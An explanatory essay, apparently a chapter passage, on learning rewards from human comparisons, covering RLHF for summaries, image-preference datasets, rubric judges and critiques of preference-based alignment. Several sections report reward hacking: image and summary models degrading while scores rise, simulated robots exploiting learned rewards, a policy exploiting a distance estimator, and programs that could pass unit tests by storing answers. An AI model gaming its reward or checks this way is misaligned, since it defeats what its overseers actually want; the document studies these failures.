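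In the third experiment, DiCGAN was trained to generate genes for proteins that kill microbes. A program estimated the probability that a gene had this property, and the gene with the higher estimate won each comparison. With 6,000 estimates, 98.8 per cent of DiCGAN's genes had an estimated probability above 0.8, compared with 29.0 per cent of Feedback GAN's. The same program supplied the preferences and graded the results, so this mostly shows that DiCGAN learned to produce genes that the program scores highly. The proteins also became more similar to known antimicrobial ones, which is some independent support, but a third of the sequences lacked the basic structure of a valid gene.

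### Knowing where to stop

Yao and colleagues prove that DiCGAN's output converges to the data the user wants, assuming that a hidden score function exists and that the critic learns it when there are enough pairs. The proof treats the distance the output moves toward that data as the same in every round. But by the paper's formula, this distance is proportional to the share of unwanted data in the training set, which shrinks as training proceeds. The distance should therefore shrink too, so the proof's estimate of how many rounds are needed looks too low.

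The comparisons also don't show how small a digit must be to be acceptable. Someone who wants only zeros and someone who wants every digit below five could both prefer the smaller digit in every pair. DiCGAN ends up generating zeros for both, unless the second person stops training in time.

*Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets the user choose a target score after training. The method learns a score function from a small set of human labels, which can be noisy scores or comparisons. It uses this function to score a large unlabelled dataset, then trains a generative model on each item together with its predicted score. The user requests a high score to get good results, but requesting a very high one pushes the model away from its training data and can reduce quality.

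### Summaries and word overlap

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that training a model to predict human-written summaries doesn't penalize inventing a fact more than choosing a different synonym. The model also learns to imitate the bad summaries in its training data.

Researchers had long scored summaries with ROUGE, a written criterion that measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference. A program can calculate it quickly, but a summary that reverses who did what to whom can still share nearly all its words with the reference.

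Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They used these to train a reward model, then trained a language model on its rewards. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written references 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times as large trained only by imitation. Part of the improvement came from the length of the summaries. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model, correcting for length lowered the preference by about 5 percentage points, to about 65 per cent.

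ROUGE became less useful as the summaries improved. It agreed with people's choices about 57 per cent of the time for summaries from the imitating models, but only about 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, for summaries from the model trained on comparisons. The reward model agreed with people 62 per cent of the time on these summaries.

When the researchers optimised an early version of the learned reward more and more strongly, the summaries first improved and then got worse. Eventually, the summaries it rated highest tended to be the ones people liked least. Summaries optimised for ROUGE began to get worse sooner and never reached the same quality. The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When someone had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4 per cent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6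 per cent of the time.

Comparing summaries took far more work than comparing clips of robots. Stiennon and colleagues report thousands of hours of labelling, and even 2,000 hours would average almost two minutes per comparison. Because of the expense, they didn't collect an equivalent set of high-quality summaries to imitate. The study therefore shows that comparisons were a better guide than ROUGE, but not that comparing summaries was a better use of people's time than writing them.

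### A million choices between images

Collections of image preferences are now much larger. *FestDPO* (2026) reports that Pick-a-Pic v2 has 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts. Users of an image-generation web application made the choices. Another dataset, HPSv2, has about 798,000 choices. *HPSv3* (2025) introduced HPDv3, a dataset of 1.17 million comparisons, some of which include real photographs. For each prompt, its creators paired every image with every other.

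Even a million comparisons can include too few of the kind a particular user needs. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *PosterReward* that design images make up only 9.9 per cent of the HPDv3 dataset. To judge posters, they created 70,000 preferences without human labellers, using three language models that can read images to compare pairs of posters. The models compared each pair in both orders to guard against order effects.

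Lai and colleagues also list five qualities that matter in a poster: visual quality, freedom from AI artefacts, correct text, faithfulness to the prompt, and beauty. They argue that a simple weighted average can't combine these into an overall judgement. For instance, a misspelt title might spoil a beautiful poster but make little difference to an ugly one. Listing the qualities was fairly easy, but the reward model had to learn the trade-offs between them from comparisons.

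The preferred image may be prettier but match the prompt less well, and a single choice can hide this trade-off. *ViPO* (2026) introduced a training method designed to cope with such noisy preferences. On Pick-a-Pic v2, using an older image model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method scored 6.87 points higher than an earlier preference method on a test of how well images match their prompts. The gain was only 2.32 points with SDXL, a stronger model.

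Some of the apparent noise may come from differences in taste. Pick-a-Pic records which user made each choice, which let *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fit a separate reward to each of 631 users. This avoids combining conflicting preferences, like those of the two roast pork tasters, but it works only for people who have already made many choices.

### Steering an image as it forms

Most of these images come from diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in many small steps. A reward model normally scores only the finished image, so the score doesn't show which steps made the image good. In *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment*, Feng, Guan and colleagues (2026) predict the score while the image is still forming.

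The researchers add 32 learned inputs, called registers, which read the diffusion model's internal state without changing it. To train the registers, they mix the same noise into both images of a pair, and the registers learn to predict which image an existing reward model ranks higher. When the mixture was 80 per cent noise, the registers still matched people's choices on 68.3 per cent of pairs, averaged over four benchmarks. HPSv3's reward model, which scored the clean images, matched 74.8 per cent.

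Because the predicted score is a smooth function of the unfinished image, a program can calculate the direction $\hat g$ in which a small change would raise the score fastest. It then adjusts each step of the diffusion process:

$$z_{\text{next}} = z_{\text{ordinary}} + \alpha\,s\,\hat g.$$

Here $z_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the result of the diffusion model's step without steering, $s$ is the size of that step, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, the adjustment is a fifth as large as the step. The steering is strongest early, when the layout is forming, and stops near the end, when it could damage fine details.

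Steering the image model SD3-Medium raised its average HPSv3 score from 8.55 to 10.70, while the best competing method that also left the model unchanged reached 9.09. Two separate measures of visual quality also improved slightly. Training the model to make these adjustments permanently raised the score to 11.57.

Optimising the score more directly can make the images worse. ReFL, an older method that adjusts the image model to maximise the reward, raised the HPSv3 score of another model, FLUX.1-dev, from 9.89 to 12.00, but one measure of visual quality fell from 72.9 to 56.8. This is reward hacking, and it happened with a reward learned from more than a million human comparisons.

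The steering results also depend on learned rewards. Feng and colleagues trained the registers on reward models' rankings, then used scores from the same models as their main measure of success. A higher score shows that the steering works as intended, but it's weaker evidence that people would prefer the images.

### Learning from a few hundred good examples

People may not need to compare anything if they can collect some examples of what they want. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Fake it till You Make it*, trained a reward model called GAN-RM with only 500 good images, which had no scores and no matching bad versions. The method works as follows:

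1. A classifier learns to tell the good images from ordinary output of the image model.
2. The image model generates ten images for each new prompt, and the classifier scores how much each one resembles the good examples.
3. The image model trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring images for each prompt, as if a person had compared them.
4. The classifier retrains on the improved output, and the process repeats.

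The classifier plays a similar role to a GAN's critic. Liu and colleagues compared GAN-RM with Diffusion-DPO, which trains the image model directly on about a million human comparisons.

| Image model | Training | ImageReward | PickScore | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None added | −0.04 | 19.46 | 72.06 |
| | Diffusion-DPO, 1 million comparisons | 0.18 | 19.87 | 68.15 |
| | GAN-RM, 500 examples | 0.24 | 20.03 | 63.61 |
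| SDXL | None added | 0.79 | 21.24 | 62.83 |
| | Diffusion-DPO, 1 million comparisons | 1.03 | 21.63 | 63.24 |
| | GAN-RM, 500 examples | 0.89 | 21.31 | 61.95 |

ImageReward and PickScore are learned from human preferences, and higher scores are better. PickScore favours Diffusion-DPO because both learned from the same comparisons. FID favours GAN-RM because it measures similarity to the collection that supplied the 500 examples. ImageReward is the fairest of the three, and on it GAN-RM did better with the older image model, while Diffusion-DPO, trained on the million comparisons, did better with SDXL.

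Liu and colleagues also asked 14 volunteers to compare images generated from 50 prompts. Against the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, the volunteers preferred GAN-RM's images 74.4 per cent of the time. They didn't compare GAN-RM with Diffusion-DPO.

This method still saves a lot of labour, but someone has to select suitable examples. The classifier learns whatever distinguishes them from ordinary output, including accidental features. If all 500 images happened to have warm colours, it would reward warm colours. The method also gives no way to aim for anything better than the examples, whereas people can keep choosing the better of two images even when both are better than anything they have seen before.

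### Criteria that a program can check

For some tasks, a written criterion works so well that comparisons add little. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the output. For a function that sorts lists, one test might check that 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3. The reward can be 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Proof checkers verify that each step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language follows from the rules. Both kinds of check are easy to repeat and always give the same result for the same work.

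A proof checker examines the whole argument, so the remaining risk is that someone has stated the wrong theorem. Unit tests cover only the inputs that someone thought of, so a program could pass them by storing the expected answers. Mathematical problems with a known answer are also easy to check, though Hu, He and colleagues point out in *CE-RM* (2026) that answers come in many formats and that a right answer doesn't show that the reasoning was sound.

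In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) say that properties such as positive sentiment and toxicity are easy to score because a classifier can detect them. They consider summaries and dialogue harder to score. A summary's quality depends on coherence, faithfulness and conciseness together, so it's difficult to collect reliable scores.

For some tasks, a program can check only part of the result. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) introduced 6,858 comparisons of websites that AI agents had built. A program could check that each website compiled, but not whether people liked using it, so users chose which of two websites they preferred. The dataset includes only comparisons in which the user spent between one and ten minutes trying out the websites, for a total of at least 114 hours.

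### Rubrics for a model judge

Many requests are harder to check than a proof but aren't purely a matter of taste. Someone who wants a short, cheerful poem about a goldfish can write a list of requirements, called a rubric, and a language model can judge how well a poem meets them. Writing a rubric takes much less work than it used to, because a language model can do that too.

Hu and colleagues tested when the model should write the rubric, using Alibaba's language model Qwen3-Max to score answers. On a benchmark with six answers per question, its accuracy was 79.8 per cent without a rubric, 81.5 per cent with a new rubric for each answer, and 83.0 per cent with one shared rubric written from the question alone. On a benchmark with two answers per question, all three results were between 90.0 and 90.6 per cent. A shared rubric seems to matter more when there are more answers to treat consistently.

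They then trained a smaller judge, CE-RM-4B, to write and apply rubrics. Its training data consisted of about 5,700 pairs of answers with a known preference. The judge wrote several rubrics for each question and scored both answers with each one. A rubric earned a reward equal to the fraction of times that the preferred answer got the higher score:

$$R = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[s_j^{\text{preferred}} > s_k^{\text{rejected}}\big].$$

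With $n = 2$ scores for each answer, a rubric that got three of the four comparisons right earned 0.75. Across five benchmarks, CE-RM-4B averaged 77.4 per cent, compared with 71.2 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nobody had to write the criteria or score any answers, but training the judge still required comparisons to show which criteria were good.

The way Hu and colleagues chose those 5,700 pairs shows the limits of rubrics. They started with about 12,000 pairs that were difficult for a small model. For each pair, Qwen3-Max wrote three rubrics and scored both answers three times with each. They kept a pair only if at least one rubric put the preferred answer ahead in every comparison of scores, which removed about half the pairs. Some of the discarded preferences were probably mistakes, but others may have reflected qualities that the rubrics didn't capture, and CE-RM-4B never learned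 from those.

One reason to use rubrics is that scoring each answer takes fewer judgements than comparing every pair. Eight answers need eight scores but 28 comparisons. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of comparisons in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*. They trained models to play fictional characters, a task in which style and personality matter and there is no correct answer. Their method divides eight answers into four random pairs and has a model judge compare each pair in both orders, which takes eight judgements. It discards a pair if the two verdicts disagree. With so few comparisons, though, the reward depends partly on luck, since a mediocre answer can win if it is paired with a poor one.

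Cao and colleagues still had to write some criteria themselves. To stop the judge's bias toward long answers from affecting training, they multiplied each winning answer's reward by the length of the shortest winner divided by that answer's own length. If the shortest winner had 50 words, a 100-word winner would have its reward halved.

Cao and colleagues also wanted the model to give varied answers when someone repeats the same prompt. A judge who compares two answers at a time can't see that all eight in a group are alike. They therefore added a reward for answers whose meaning was far from the group's average, as measured by another neural network. With both rewards, the model's answers to a prompt formed about 30 per cent more distinct clusters than with a standard method.

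## What comparisons still require and leave open

When a judge compares ten-second clips of the delivery robot, each clip ends before the consequences of the robot's actions are clear. If a clip ends with the robot driving away from the desk, the judge has to decide whether that matters.

### Reward collected and chances wasted

The Bradley–Terry model for clips assumes that it doesn't matter. Under this model, the probability of preferring a clip depends only on the rewards collected during it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the sum of these rewards the *partial return*. They propose that people judge by *regret* instead, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour:

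$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the clip, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected return the robot could still earn from state $s$. If the robot does everything right during the clip, its regret is zero.

Suppose the delivery robot has its original reward (−1 per second, −20 per bump and +100 for the delivery), moves at one metre per second and starts 40 metres from the desk.

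| Ten-second clip | Partial return | Best possible total before the clip | Best possible total after the clip | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives 10 metres towards the desk | −10 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Drives 10 metres away from the desk | −10 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Pushes past a chair that blocks the only way out, then drives towards the desk | −30 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

By partial return, the first two clips are equally good and the third is the worst. By regret, the third is as good as the first, since the robot couldn't have avoided the chair. In a similar example from Knox and colleagues, one car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another escapes a crash with only a scrape.

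To judge by regret, a person needs to know where the desk is and whether there was another way past the chair, and the clip may not show either. If builders had closed the direct route, driving the other way would have been the right choice, and the second clip would have had no regret even though it looked the same.

If chance plays no part, the two models agree when both runs start in the same state and continue to the end. Judges can then avoid the problem by watching complete runs, but this takes longer. When chance does play a part, regret depends on the quality of the decision, not on luck. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision even if the ticket wins, but a judge has to know the odds to recognize that.

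To find out how people actually judge, Knox and colleagues built a game in which a van crosses a 10 × 10 grid. Each move costs a dollar or two, reaching the destination earns $50, and hitting a sheep costs $50 and ends the trip. Participants learned these values and practised driving before comparing clips. The researchers designed the game so that bad moves were easy to recognise but the best route was hard to work out.

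The final dataset had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average logistic loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.57 for the regret model, which means they typically gave people's actual answers probabilities of 50, 54 and 57 per cent. The regret model predicted better than the partial return model, but neither predicted well. Both models led to near-optimal driving with large sets of comparisons, but the regret model did so more often with small sets.

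### When the program assumes the wrong model

Fitting partial return to answers based on regret may do less harm than it seems. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that the program then learns how much each action loses compared with the best one. For the delivery robot, a second of driving towards the desk scores 0, while a second of driving away scores −2 because the robot wastes that second and needs another to get back.

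A robot trained on these numbers still goes to the desk, and it gets guidance at every step. Potential-based shaping would produce the same numbers if the potential of each state were the best return still available from it. This may be why the usual method works well even though it describes poorly how people judge.

If errors in the learned numbers give a loop through the corridor a slightly positive total, though, the robot may circle forever. The numbers also depend on the building's layout. They penalise the second clip because the desk is in the other direction, so they would be wrong in a building where the desk is somewhere else. The original reward would still work there.

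The distinction matters less for a chatbot that answers a single message, because the whole run is one step. In a long conversation, a judge comparing two replies must again decide whether to consider how each would affect the rest of the conversation.

### Teaching people to answer as the model expects

Researchers can also influence how people answer so that their answers fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with the van game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They showed people each clip's partial return or regret, trained them to calculate one of these quantities, or changed the wording of the question. The table shows how often people's answers matched the intended model.

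| Method | Partial return, control group | Partial return, influenced group | Regret, control group | Regret, influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training people to use it | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training in one game, testing in another | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

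Showing the quantity isn't practical, because calculating it requires the reward function that the comparisons are supposed to reveal. Training is practical but roughly doubled the length of a session, while rewording the question adds no time. Asking people which path had "better immediate outcomes", instead of which they preferred, moved their answers towards partial return. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" made no clear difference, perhaps because people already judged that way. The first row is based on about 40 people per group and the others on only nine or ten.

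Answers that fit the preference model better didn't always produce a better reward. People trained to use partial return followed it closely, but the rewards learned from their answers often led to poor driving. This was partly because too few clips showed trips that ended early, so the data didn't show whether a longer trip was good or bad. These people also agreed less with the rule they were taught, rating their agreement 4.2 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 6.3 for people trained to use regret.

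Many people also didn't understand the game well enough to judge it, even after receiving instructions and practising driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed the data of 19 of the 49 participants in the training experiment and 33 of the 60 in the rewording experiment, because these participants had failed a comprehension test or chosen one of the worst possible outcomes. People comparing clips still had to understand the task, even though they didn't have to write a reward function.

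### Instructions are also a written criterion

The instructions for the van game settled most of what a judge might otherwise have decided. They described the goal as making as much money as possible and gave a dollar value for everything on the road. A sheep was worth $50, so a judge who thought killing it was much worse than that had no way to say so. The instructions for people trained on partial return even told them to ignore whether a path might lead to a higher score later.

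The researchers fixed the criterion because they needed a known reward to compare the results with. But ordinary labelling instructions also contain part of the criterion. When Christiano and colleagues told judges to prefer clips in which a robot stood upright, they were choosing an attribute to reward, much as a programmer would.

When instructions are vague, each judge has to fill in the rest. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people had a lot of freedom to interpret principles such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and often did so differently. In other studies they cite, people changed their answers when they believed an AI system would learn from them, sometimes going against their own judgement to teach it a norm. These findings suggest that preferences, like survey answers, depend on the question and on what people think it is for.

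Still, instructions are easier to write than a reward function. "Don't crowd people in the corridor" is clear enough for a human judge, who can work out that passing someone in a doorway differs from passing someone in a wide lobby. A reward function needs distances and weights for both cases. The instructions only have to cover what judges wouldn't know or would disagree about, though it can be hard to predict what that will be.

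### An order that nobody holds

People can still disagree when they all follow the same instructions. Researchers use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but doesn't appear in the data, such as a judge's job or whether a parcel is urgent.

Suppose 60 per cent of the judges work in the offices and 40 per cent are cleaners. They compare a fast, a moderate and a slow delivery. The office staff rank them fast, moderate, slow. The cleaners, who have to share the corridor with the robot, rank them moderate, slow, fast. If judges compare each pair equally often, the results are as follows:

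| | Against fast | Against moderate | Against slow | Sum of win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast wins | – | 60% | 60% | 120 |
| Moderate wins | 40% | – | 100% | 140 |
| Slow wins | 40% | 0% | – | 40 |

When each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks items by their total wins, so it puts the moderate delivery first, the fast one second and the slow one last. None of the judges ranked them in that order. The model predicts that the moderate delivery beats the fast one 58 per cent of the time, but the actual figure is 40 per cent. Most judges prefer fast to moderate, moderate to slow and fast to slow, so the majority preferences aren't circular.

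The moderate delivery may well be a fair compromise, but nobody decided that it was. It came first because of its wins against the slow delivery. If the slow delivery hadn't been in the data, the fast one would have come first. So whoever picks the runs to compare can change the outcome without meaning to.

One remedy is to record who gave each answer and in what situation, then fit a separate reward for each group. Another is to learn a separate reward for each value, such as speed or quiet, and weight these rewards according to the situation. Either way, someone has to know which differences between people and situations to record, and the second method also requires choosing the weights.

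### Accurate on the test, wrong in use

Even when every judge applies the same standard perfectly, their comparisons cover only the behaviour the judges saw. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters on three simulated robot tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a patient and scratching a patient's itch. For each task, they produced runs of varying quality by adding random actions to a good policy. A program then made 52,326 comparisons, always choosing the run with the higher true reward.

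| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher return than it gave a good policy trained on the true reward, so the failure came from the learned reward and not from the algorithm that optimized it.

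In the feeding task, the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In nearly all the training runs, the spoon had approached the mouth from the front. If $d$ is the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, the true reward rises as $|d|$ gets smaller, but the learned reward rises as $d$ gets smaller. The two rewards agree while the spoon is in front of the mouth, but once it passes the mouth, $d$ becomes negative and the learned reward keeps rising. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun at high speed because fast movement had been slightly correlated with good runs.

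There are exactly 52,326 pairs among 324 runs, so the data probably contained far less variety than the number of comparisons suggests. Comparing every pair of runs can't show what people think of a spoon behind the head if none of the runs includes that.

The reward model's inputs also mattered. When they didn't include information about the food in the feeding task, success fell from 97.3 to 4.0 per cent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time without that information. In the reaching task, performance got steadily worse as Tien and colleagues gave the reward model joint angles and speeds that had no effect on the true reward.

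Reward models with better test accuracy didn't reliably lead to better behaviour. Some with 99.5 per cent accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5 per cent.

### How a rare mistake takes over

A simple calculation shows how a reward can be accurate on a test and still produce terrible behaviour. Suppose the reward model ranks all but a fraction $q$ of runs correctly, and wrongly puts that fraction above everything else. Two runs drawn at random include at least one of the misjudged runs with probability

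$$1 - (1-q)^2 \approx 2q.$$

If $q$ is one in a thousand, the model gets at least 99.8 per cent of test comparisons right. But the test measures the average error over the recorded runs, while training searches for the run with the highest reward. A policy that fully succeeds in maximising the reward will therefore produce a misjudged run every time, the one whose reward the model overestimates most.

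One remedy is the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the data. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the old probability of a run with reward $r$ by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the model overrates the misjudged runs by an amount $\Delta$ and rates all the others equally, the policy produces misjudged runs with probability

$$\frac{q\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}{1 - q + q\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}.$$

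With $q$ at one in a thousand, this is about 3 per cent when $\Delta$ is 3.5 times $\beta$, about half when it is 6.9 times $\beta$, and 96 per cent when it is 10 times $\beta$. The penalty therefore works well against small overestimates and poorly against large ones. A stronger penalty also limits how much the policy can improve where the reward is right.

Tien and colleagues tried a penalty of this kind on their robots, and it made the results even worse. They used a second neural network to estimate the distance from the training data, and the policy learned to exploit that network's mistakes as well.

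### Rewards that can't train a second robot

A more direct remedy is to keep asking for comparisons while the policy trains, as Christiano and colleagues did. When the robot arm starts to spin, a judge can compare a spinning run with one that reaches the target.

Collecting comparisons while a policy trains mainly corrects the reward for what that policy happens to do. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the finished reward could train a new policy from scratch. The experiment used a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, and a program judged the comparisons. It varied how much the first policy practised between rounds of comparisons but kept the number of comparisons the same. More practice made the first policy better, but new policies trained on the resulting reward did worse.

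McKinney and colleagues suggest that this happened because a policy that practises a lot soon runs well, so most of the clips show good running. The reward model learns to distinguish good running from slightly better running, but few of its training clips show a robot learning to run. A new policy moves clumsily at first, and the reward gives it little useful guidance.

A smaller experiment suggests that averaging several reward networks partly solves the problem. An agent had to stay in the inner of two connected rooms. The first policy rarely left that room, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer one, and a single reward network sometimes gave places there very high rewards by accident. Some new policies pursued these rewards and scored close to zero on the true reward. With the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the first one, because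 the networks made different mistakes and averaging reduced them. It isn't clear whether averaging would work as well on harder tasks, where all the networks might learn the same misleading correlation.

Someone who needs only one trained robot can keep the policy and discard the reward. But a written reward can be reused with a new robot or a better learning algorithm. A learned reward fully replaces a written one only if it can also be reused this way, so researchers who report only the first policy's results may overstate how well the replacement works.

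### Asking for the reason as well

A judge could also say why one run is better. Suppose a robot has to pick up the larger of two cubes, and the larger cube is red in every training run. No number of comparisons of these runs can show whether size or colour matters, but a judge can make that clear by adding "because the cube is larger".

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use reasons in this way. Their method, ReCouPLe, represents each run as a list of numbers $\phi$, and a language model turns the stated reason into another list, $\psi$. The method splits $\phi$ into two parts:

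$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

The first part lies in the direction of the reason, the second contains everything else, and both contribute to the run's reward. During training, the first part has to explain the judge's preference. In the stricter version of the method, the second part also has to contribute about the same reward to both runs. Colour can then have little effect on the result.

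The researchers tested this on several tasks with the colours swapped, so that a model relying on colour would choose the wrong cube. On the picking task, a reward trained without reasons got 54 per cent of comparisons right. Adding a second task, in which the larger cube was always blue, raised this to 60 per cent. With reasons as well, the stricter version reached 82 per cent, and 78 per cent when only a quarter of the comparisons had one. Doubling the number of comparisons helped much more with reasons than without.

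The benefit varied between versions and tasks. The looser version reached only 63 per cent on the same test, though it did better than the stricter one on some tasks where preferences had many different reasons. Reasons slightly lowered accuracy on one task in a set of four. All the tests were simulated, and a program supplied the reasons, which were always relevant. A person might give a vague reason or fail to notice what influenced their choice.

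Giving a reason also requires more of the judge than saying which of two runs is better, because a reason such as "larger cubes are better" states part of a general criterion that applies to every run. Still, looking at two runs makes the criterion easier to think of, and no one has to give it a weight.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Some critics object to treating preferences as the goal at all. Tan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that people construct preferences from reasons and values. A preference shows which option a person thinks is better but not why, and without the reasons it is hard to predict what the person would endorse in a new situation. The robot that reached behind the patient's head is a simple example, since its reward matched nearly all the preferences but not the reason for them.

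Their second argument is that some options can't be ranked. One of their examples is a person who must choose between staying in a democratic country, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option and still not consider them equally good. If the options were equally good, a slightly better salary abroad would make the person prefer to move, but for many people it wouldn't. A reward function gives every option a number, so it has to rank one above the other or make them equal.

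Researchers often lose the evidence of such cases when they prepare the data. In the van experiments, people could answer "can't tell", and the researchers excluded these answers. There, the answer probably meant that someone couldn't work out which route was better, but in other settings it might mean that neither option was better.

Preferences also change over time and depend on what is available, and some are objectionable. Tan and colleagues therefore propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on these standards.

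However, they accept that reward learning can work in narrow settings where people are willing to trade their values against each other, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. Defenders of comparisons can say that most successful examples are of this kind. Someone comparing two deliveries is judging how well a robot delivers parcels, and nobody expects the answer to represent everything that person values.

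Defenders of comparisons can also treat them as evidence about a standard instead of as the standard itself. If the people who use a building agree on how a robot should behave in its corridors, a judge can say which of two runs follows the agreement better, which would help with cases the agreement doesn't spell out. The judge would then be interpreting a shared rule and could get it wrong, whereas people are usually the authority on their own preferences.

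This defence is weaker for an assistant that spends years helping someone with every part of their life. Its advice may change what the person wants, so later comparisons would partly reflect the assistant's influence. Asking the person which of two answers is better can't show whether that influence was good for them.
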